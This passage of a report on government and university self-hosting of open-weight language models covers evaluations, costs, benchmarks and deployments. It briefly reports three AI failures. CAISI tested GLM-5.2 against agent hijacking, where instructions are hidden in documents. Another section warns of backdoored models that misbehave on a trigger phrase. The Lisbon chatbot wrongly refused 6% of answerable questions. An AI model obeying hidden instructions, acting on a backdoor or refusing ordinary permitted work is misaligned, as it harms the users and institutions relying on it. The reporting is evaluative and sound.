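| Gervásio 70B without the pages | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with website pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The Lisbon system and the commercial one were effectively tied. The largest gap between their average scores on the 146 questions was 0.12 points, and the margin of error for that difference could be about 0.3 points if scores typically varied by 1.5 points from question to question. Giving the model the right pages improved its answers by roughly half a point. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, did much worse even with the pages, so an agency could not use it to save money without getting worse answers.

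The result is weaker because the team used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The team had made Gervásio 70B from that model, and a language model may favour answers written in a style like its own. The researchers also develop the Gervásio models. Human graders who didn't know which system had written each answer would have given better evidence. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the team typed its questions into the commercial chatbot by hand in October 2025, and the supplier has not disclosed which model the chatbot used.

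The Lisbon chatbot was overcautious and gave no useful answer to 6% of the answerable questions because it misclassified them as off-topic. It refused 98% of the 61 requests that a government chatbot should refuse, such as one for a dirty joke, and the commercial chatbot refused all of them.

It could also be slow. With ten Nvidia L40 chips and 100 people using it at once, 95% of requests took up to 30 seconds for every 100 tokens (about 75 words). With 500 users, that rose to 89 seconds.

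### Comparing models on German government work

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) say that, in their experience, German agencies often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin. They work for Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned company that prints passports and provides digital services, and built the MÖVE benchmark to give agencies better evidence. It tests 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions and identifying topics, all in German. It also covers invented facts, political values, energy use and the provider's transparency.

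Dalerci and colleagues found that no model was best at everything and that a model's size was a poor guide to its quality. This seems to contradict the Portuguese result because MÖVE compares models from many developers, released between late 2023 and late 2025, so a recent small model can beat an older large one. The Lisbon team compared large and small versions of the same model.

MÖVE is more useful for choosing among open-weight models than for comparing them with frontier closed models. Its only closed models from OpenAI are GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, and it includes no Claude or closed Gemini models. An open-weight model that matches GPT-4o might still be far behind Claude Fable 5.2. But many of the open-weight models were also old, and most ran at reduced precision, so the benchmark does not consistently favour them.

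Its summary scores should also be interpreted with caution. Dalerci and colleagues average four measures: two of general similarity to a reference summary, one of factual correctness and one of whether the model wrote in German. A summary of a disability claim could omit one consultant's letter and still closely resemble the reference. The test also cut off the end of any document that was too long for a model, and an eighty-page claim would be too long for several of the models.

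### API prices and the cost of a server

Branco and colleagues call their chatbot affordable but do not say how much it costs. Their technical figures and current API prices are enough for a rough estimate.

Suppose each question sends the model 10,000 tokens, the most the Lisbon system allows, and the answer is 100 tokens long. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices a question costs 2.1 cents. Suppose also that the agency can rent the ten chips for $1 an hour each. The server then costs $7,200 for a 30-day month, however many people use it. So:

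break-even volume = monthly server cost / API cost per question = $7,200 / $0.021 ≈ 343,000 questions

| Questions per month | API at $2 and $10 | API at a tenth of that price | Rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $210 | $21 | $7,200 |
| 343,000 | $7,200 | $720 | $7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | $21,000 | $2,100 | $7,200 |

Gervásio 70B is much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the agency should compare its server with a cheap hosted model of similar quality, using the column for a cheaper API. At a tenth of the price, the break-even point rises to about 3.4 million questions a month, or 114,000 a day. The Lisbon server could generate about 12,000 short answers an hour with waits of half a minute, so it would have to run at that rate for nine and a half hours every day to break even. Long prompts could slow it further.

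Buying the server lowers the monthly cost if the agency uses it for long enough. If the server costs $120,000, lasts four years and uses $500 of electricity a month, the total is $3,000 a month. The break-even point at the higher API price then falls to about 143,000 questions a month. Adding one engineer at $10,000 a month raises it to about 619,000.

The best open-weight models cost far more to host. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at four bits each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes of memory, about thirty times what the Lisbon model needs. Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would hold the weights and leave room for the computation. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting the chips would cost about $34,600 a month.

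An eighty-page disability claim might contain 40,000 tokens, and its summary 500. Summarising it through Moonshot's API would cost 8.5 cents, so summarising all 82,645 unprocessed claims at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs would cost about $7,000. Using Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $14,000. The rented chips would be cheaper than Moonshot's API only above roughly 407,000 claims a month, assuming they could process that many.

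An office with this workload would not save money by hosting Kimi itself. If it cleared the whole backlog in one month, it would pay about $27,500 more than Moonshot charges, but it would control which version of the model it uses, the logs and when the model is shut off. Hosting a smaller model that passed the office's tests would give it the same control for much less.

### Leaked questions and weak opponents

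*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind proprietary ones on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions. The models may have seen the public questions in training, but the private benchmarks may also measure different skills.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An agency that looked only at the public test would have expected a much smaller gap on PortBench.

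Researchers can also make a model look better by comparing it with a weak baseline. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a team that checked seven papers claiming to have improved models' reasoning and found that the papers had substantially understated how well the models did beforehand.

This can happen without dishonesty, because small choices in a test affect the score. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the prompt its developer recommends for mathematics problems, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. A team that spends weeks adjusting prompts for its own model and an hour on its competitor's will probably get a misleading result.

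Many of the people running these comparisons have an interest in the outcome. DeepSeek placed V4 Pro near Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI measured it at the level of the older GPT-5, according to Digital Today. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Stoltz and colleagues favour small, open models, mainly because other researchers can rerun them, but they advise testing the whole system on the task it will do.

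A benefits office could compare an open-weight model with a proprietary one by having both summarize several hundred old claims and asking caseworkers to mark the omissions without telling them which model wrote each summary. The office should use claims that have never been online and put equal effort into each model's prompts.

### American tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so a public body that wants to depend less on American providers may end up choosing a Chinese model. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own cloud servers. Anyone with enough computing power can check the results the same way, although a version hosted by Z.ai or another company might behave differently.

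One set of tests measured resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. An agent processing benefit claims would face this risk because it reads files that strangers send in. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed models.

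GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse than the American models. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often. Users who host an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Weak safeguards are mainly a risk to the wider public and would not make the model worse at summarising claims.

A low score on hacking may not matter to most offices. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The result would give a hospital reason to prefer an American model for finding flaws in its own systems, but would be little help in choosing a model for discharge letters.

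The evidence on political slant dates from September 2025, when CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in its comparison. Its report on GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. In its AI plan, the administration had directed CAISI to research political slant and publish evaluations where appropriate.

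Khanna belongs to the opposition party, but a former State Department official makes a related criticism in Just Security. The official says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. The lack of recent findings is therefore not evidence that newer Chinese models are free of political slant.

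The risk depends on the task. Slant would probably have little effect on a list of a claimant's medical conditions, but it could seriously distort a briefing on Taiwan. A foreign ministry can test a downloaded model with its own questions before using it, without waiting for Washington to publish. MÖVE offers a partial template, since it checks whether models' answers support or oppose eight values in the German constitution and whether they state German parties' positions correctly.

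## Experience reports: institutions that run their own models

Some of the universities, ministries and hospitals that run open-weight models have published accounts of how they do it. The writers have usually built the system they describe, so they know it in detail but also want it to look good. Teams whose staff tried the new tool and went back to ChatGPT have little reason to write about it. The accounts are good evidence of the work involved and of the problems that even successful teams meet, but not of how often self-hosting fails.

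*Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) reports the experience of more than 80 people from universities, computing centres and similar European projects, collected at a workshop in Delft, the Netherlands, in March 2026. It presents their experience as observations from practice, not as representative findings.

### From download to retirement

Suppose the benefits office summarises disability claims with an open-weight model on its own server. It first needs a model whose licence allows government use for as long as the office wants. If the developer can revoke the licence, as Meta can with Llama, the office might lose the right to use the model even though it still has a copy.

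A German office could use MÖVE, a benchmark of German administrative tasks, to shortlist models. According to Bundesdruckerei's *MÖVE-Benchmark geht online* (2026), the public version covers more than 50 models, and the company is working on it with Germany's IT security agency and a Fraunhofer security institute. The office would still have to test the shortlisted models on the claims it handles.

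The weights then have to fit into the memory of the office's graphics chips:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. On a 48-gigabyte chip, the 4-bit version leaves at most 13 gigabytes for the text being processed. Llama 3.3 70B needs about a third of a megabyte per token of that text, so a 40,000-token disability claim would fill the remaining space and a second caseworker would have to wait. Branco and colleagues capped the length of requests to their Lisbon chatbot partly for this reason. The office could buy more chips. It could also split each claim into parts or use a smaller model, but either change could affect the summaries.

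Serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and Ollama, loads the weights and processes requests. The office also needs a gateway that checks who is asking, limits each person's use and passes each request to the right model, as well as a program that extracts the text from each file. People at the Delft workshop criticised the default extractor in Open WebUI, a popular chat interface, for picking up only a document's headers. A fault like that could lose a consultant's letter before it reached the model, and examining the weights would not reveal why.

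The office also decides what to log. To reconstruct a decision, it needs the file, the instruction, the unedited summary and the exact version of everything that produced the summary. But these logs would hold medical details and a record of how each caseworker works, so the office needs rules on who may read them and when to delete them.

The office should rerun its test claims before launch and after any change to the model, its precision, the serving software or the chips. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that users' software call a model by a general alias, so that administrators can replace the model behind it without breaking anything. This also lets the office make silent changes of its own, which it can avoid by announcing each replacement and logging the exact version behind the alias. When it retires a model, it should keep the weights, software and settings for as long as claimants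 can appeal against decisions the model contributed to.

### The duties that change hands

Self-hosting moves most of a provider's work to the institution, though not all of it.

| Duty | Closed model through an API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a version available and unchanged | Provider | Institution |
| Repair failed chips and security holes | Provider | Institution |
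| Watch for misuse | Provider and institution | Institution |
| Keep records of prompts and answers | Institution, with some at the provider | Institution |
| Check that answers are good enough for the job | Institution | Institution |
| Explain what the model learned from | Provider | Developer, if it is willing |

Self-hosting makes it easier for a tribunal to find the responsible party. If an office's summaries began omitting letters in April, the tribunal can ask the office what it changed that month, and the office cannot answer that a provider refuses to tell it. The office is also responsible if it kept no records.

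Ahmed and colleagues report that universities are unsure how to divide legal responsibility among developers, operators, institutions and users when someone puts a hosted open model to harmful use. For *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) asked teams on German federal projects to rate their own skills out of ten. The averages were about eight for subject knowledge, six for AI and five for law. Projects could be delayed or even abandoned when the team knew little law and found the rules unclear.

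### University servers with a few chips

Nebula, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, runs several open models on two graphics chips and has handled up to about 35 people at once. The university set it up so that researchers would not have to send sensitive data to outside companies. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, uses one machine with three Nvidia L40S chips and mainly serves people who connect their own software to it. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, is piloting a national service called AI Hub that suspends models when nobody is using them.

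These services are small compared with the commercial AI that staff and students already use. Two or three chips can serve a research group well but cannot replace ChatGPT across a university. One institution at the workshop counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI providers, many of them probably not covered by any agreement it had made. A single Delft engineering course with 300 students needs dependable access for ten weeks of weekly assignments.

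Blablador, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, was at first largely one person's work and ran on gaming chips. It now has four people, is hiring more and can use supercomputers. Four engineers at $10,000 a month each would cost more than renting the sixteen chips that could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an institution that budgets only for hardware may leave out the larger expense.

Operators often had problems that a buyer would not expect. At Blablador, Nvidia's expensive Grace Hopper chips failed often, while the gaming chips were surprisingly stable. The team is also replacing a piece of serving software that is no longer actively supported. Agents caused sudden peaks in demand that could far exceed ordinary use, and both Blablador and AI Hub had to limit requests. Academic computing centres may also shut down for scheduled maintenance instead of repairing machines while they run.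 Researchers can usually wait a day, but a benefits office with legal deadlines may need a second server.

### Germany's federal platform

KIPITZ is a shared AI portal for German federal agencies, run by the government's IT service centre, ITZBund. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compared it with six other German systems as they stood in October 2025. About 50 models were available to run on ITZBund's own computers. An agency and ITZBund estimate together how many chips the agency needs. The agency pays for the chips and receives an allowance of tokens, while ITZBund runs them. Pooling the chips leaves fewer of them idle.

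The arrangement also makes the total cost hard to see. According to heise online's *Invisible Revolution*, the government planned to spend €1.7 million on KIPITZ in 2026, while the hardware is estimated to cost €40 million. If agencies pay for most of that hardware, a member of parliament who looked only at the platform's budget would miss almost all the cost.

The other systems differ widely in where their models run.

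| System | Main user | Models in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KIPITZ | Federal agencies | Own computers, with cloud models for uncritical work |
| NRW.Genius | State of North Rhine-Westphalia | Own computers and cloud |
| AIGude | State of Hesse | Mixtral 8x7B on five of the state's own chips |
| LLMoin | City-state of Hamburg | OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud |
| MUCGPT | City of Munich | Included GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's cloud |

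Munich publishes the source code of MUCGPT, so anyone can inspect or reuse the application. But open code does not protect the city if OpenAI retires the model or changes its terms. The city also forbids staff to enter personal data because of the models it uses. KIPITZ, by contrast, can run open-weight models on the government's own computers, but heise online describes the platform around them as closed-source, so an outsider could download the same model and still not know what instructions or filters the platform adds.

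Self-hosting is also common elsewhere in the federal government. In February 2025, Wachsmann and colleagues collected answers from 33 federal projects that used or planned to use language models, 15 of them already in operation. The model ran locally in 17 projects. Teams had chosen Meta's Llama 11 times, Mistral's models 7 times, OpenAI's 5 times and DeepSeek's 3 times. Only 11 projects could switch freely between models from different developers, so even a team that has its own copy of Llama can face a good deal of work to replace it. Nobody independently checked the teams' answers.

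Wachsmann and colleagues concluded that a failure of the AI tools would not stop any agency from functioning, because the tools only supported staff. That may change as staff retire. Dalerci and colleagues note that more than a million of Germany's 5.4 million public employees will probably retire by 2030. If agencies use AI to do some of those employees' work, they will depend on it more, even if they host the model themselves.

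There is little evidence of benefits. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, expects his ministry's in-house AI software, Spark Workflow, to speed up administrative procedures considerably. In an interview with Menhard (2026), *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen*, the digital policy expert Stefan Kaufmann called such assumptions hard to substantiate and said the minister had left many questions open. A ministry that controls its software can measure how long a procedure takes with and without it, but it has to choose to do so and publish the result.

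Austria began giving staff in the Federal Chancellery an assistant called GovGPT in July 2026, with other ministries to follow, according to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026). Civil servants can use it to draft text, summarise long documents and search their own files. The processing takes place in the federal computing centre.

### A British trial in Amazon's cloud

Britain's Department for Business and Trade wanted to analyse sensitive documents, such as trade agreements and replies to consultations, without sending them to a public AI tool. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the department installed open models on its internal data platform, cut off from the public internet. The department wrote a small software package to help analysts use the models, which teams share to save money. Lambert, a data scientist there, says the cost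 of graphics chips is one of the biggest challenges.

The models run on Amazon's computers, though the department calls this self-hosting. The department controls which model it runs and who can use it, and no AI developer receives its documents. Amazon could still raise its prices or suspend the account, and the department would then have to move its models to other computers.

The first trial had 15 users, who gave positive feedback and had no critical problems. That is too few users to reveal uncommon faults. A serious problem that affects one user in twenty would have a 46% chance of affecting none of the 15.

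### Apertus on donated computers

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The model is fully open, so anyone who suspects a bias can search its training data for the cause.

Many people who might want to use Apertus have no computer that can run it, so a nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, offers free access to it and other public models. Tan and colleagues describe the organisation as Apertus's main host and say it relies on computing power from donors in several countries.

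A free service that depends on donors is a poor basis for a legal duty such as deciding benefit claims, because donors can leave. The service might also send claims to computers whose owners have no contract with the benefits office. But the office could use it to try Apertus on invented claims before spending anything on hardware.

Tan and colleagues point out that when many institutions host their own copies of an open model, each learns about different mistakes and the developer may hear of none of them. A provider such as OpenAI can study problems across all the customers whose data it is allowed to use. A public host could ask users for permission to send examples of bad answers to the model's developer.

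### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Hospitals in China adopted open-weight models unusually fast. In a 2025 commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Dian Zeng and colleagues reported that at least 300 hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models since January, including to support diagnosis. Most installed the models on their own systems to protect patients' data. Zeng and colleagues warned that this also makes each hospital responsible for security, and that many lack the defences they need. They also worried that doctors would rely on answers that sound plausible but are wrong.

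The figure counts hospitals that adopted DeepSeek and doesn't measure whether patients benefited or came to harm. It also includes hospitals that run very different models. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and needs about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. DeepSeek also released much smaller models, trained to imitate the full one, that fit on a single chip. Two hospitals that both say they use DeepSeek may therefore have systems of very different quality, in which case a study of one would be of little use to the other.

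### Permission to audit and actual audits

Institutions that hold their own weights and logs can invite an auditor without a provider's permission, but none of those described here appears to have published an independent audit. The closest equivalent is for KIPITZ, one copy of which officials have approved for documents at Germany's lowest classification level. That approval concerns security and does not establish whether summaries are complete or treat groups of people equally.

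Tiemann and Wachsmann used public sources and interviews with the project teams, but could not establish how far the seven systems check the accuracy of their answers. Outsiders can study Apertus in detail and question the Lisbon chatbot on a public website, but they cannot use either to check how a particular ministry has configured its own system.

Some institutions have also chosen not to keep the records an auditor would need. Nebula counts tokens and active users but does not log conversations. MUCGPT stored chat history only in each user's browser. These are sensible ways to protect students and staff who use a general assistant, but a benefits office that did the same could not find out how many of its case summaries had left out a letter. It could instead store each summary in the claimant's file, under the rules that already protect the medical evidence, and keep the statistics on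 its employees separate.

Tan and colleagues suggest that governments make audit access a condition of public funding. They also want hosts to keep dated versions of their models, and the organisation that runs the computers to be separate from the one being evaluated. These measures should be easier to require of a public body than of OpenAI, because the government already pays for the system and there are few trade secrets to protect.

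### Chips, clouds and dead ends

All these institutions still need chips, mostly from Nvidia, and some are also adopting its software. Materna's *AI initiative for the federal government* (2025) describes a pilot that combines KIPITZ with Nvidia's commercial AI software to help government programmers. Such software saves work at first, but an institution that later switches to another company's chips may have to rebuild part of its system.

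Germany is also hiring companies to build a larger AI platform for its federal, state and local governments. T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) announced in May that Deutsche Telekom and SAP had won the contract, after Google and the German IT company adesso withdrew complaints about the procurement. Using two German suppliers reduces the risk that the US government could shut the platform down, but they could still become as hard to replace as Palantir has been for the NHS.

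Dependence on the developers of open models is harder to see, because nothing stops working when they lose interest. An institution may build its service on a published checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and expect to move to a better one every year. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, warn that it may reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing or chooses a stricter licence. The institution can still fine-tune the old checkpoint, but it cannot rebuild the model with different data or a new design, because the developer never released the training data and recipe.

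Many of the most important open-weight developers are Chinese, and their plans can change. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is only weak evidence that developers are moving away from open weights, because Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones, and its competitor Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. An institution whose software works with several developers' models needs only one of those developers to keep releasing the weights of good models.

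Lin and colleagues also object that nobody can fully check a model of unknown origin. A developer or an attacker could have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and running it on an isolated computer would not remove the fault. Researchers can retrain a model to correct the biases they find, but their tests may miss others. If the model is fully open, they could train it again without the offending data, but this would be expensive for a large model and might make it worse at other tasks.

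In this project at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Lin and colleagues are trying to show that an institution can build some models from scratch. Their first is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They trained it on public data, mostly with a handful of chips, and found it competitive with rerankers that others had built from open-weight models. A benefits office could use a reranker to find the pages of a claim most likely to mention a diagnosis, though summarising those pages would be much harder. Lin and colleagues do not expect to compete with frontier companies on general ability, and they expect their first complete search systems to combine their own models with a proprietary one.

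### Fallbacks and mixed arrangements

Several of these institutions already mix open and closed models. NRW.Genius sorts work by how sensitive the data are. Personal and other sensitive data go to models on the state's own computers, ordinary data may go to approved cloud models, and data that need no protection go to models on Microsoft's cloud. Nebula gives researchers a single address for its local models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Researchers can therefore switch models easily, provided they record which model answered.

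A benefits office could use a closed model for most claims and keep an open-weight one as a fallback. It would need to use the fallback regularly on real claims, since a model that nobody has used for a year may fail when the office needs it. An office that handles 2,000 claims a week could run 100 of them through both models and have caseworkers compare the summaries. But a server bought for 100 claims a week could not suddenly process 2,000, so the office would have to decide beforehand which claims come first or arrange for extra capacity at a public computing centre.

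Sharing a host makes that capacity cheaper because not every institution needs it on the same day. But many agencies would need it at once if they all lost the same provider, for example through an order that covered all of Anthropic's models. People at the Delft workshop also discussed letting different universities host different models for one another, but doubted that the universities could easily agree on who would pay, who would keep the service running and how reliable it had to be.

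Another option is to use an open model by default and pay for a closed one only where it does noticeably better. Some workshop participants thought that open models about six months behind closed ones were acceptable for many academic uses. Staff could start with a small model and choose a larger one when they need it, which would also save energy. If the office found that the open model summarised short claims as well as Claude but missed diagnoses in files of more than fifty pages, it could send only the long files to Claude. Those files probably hold the most medical detail, so the office would be sending its most sensitive records to an outside company.
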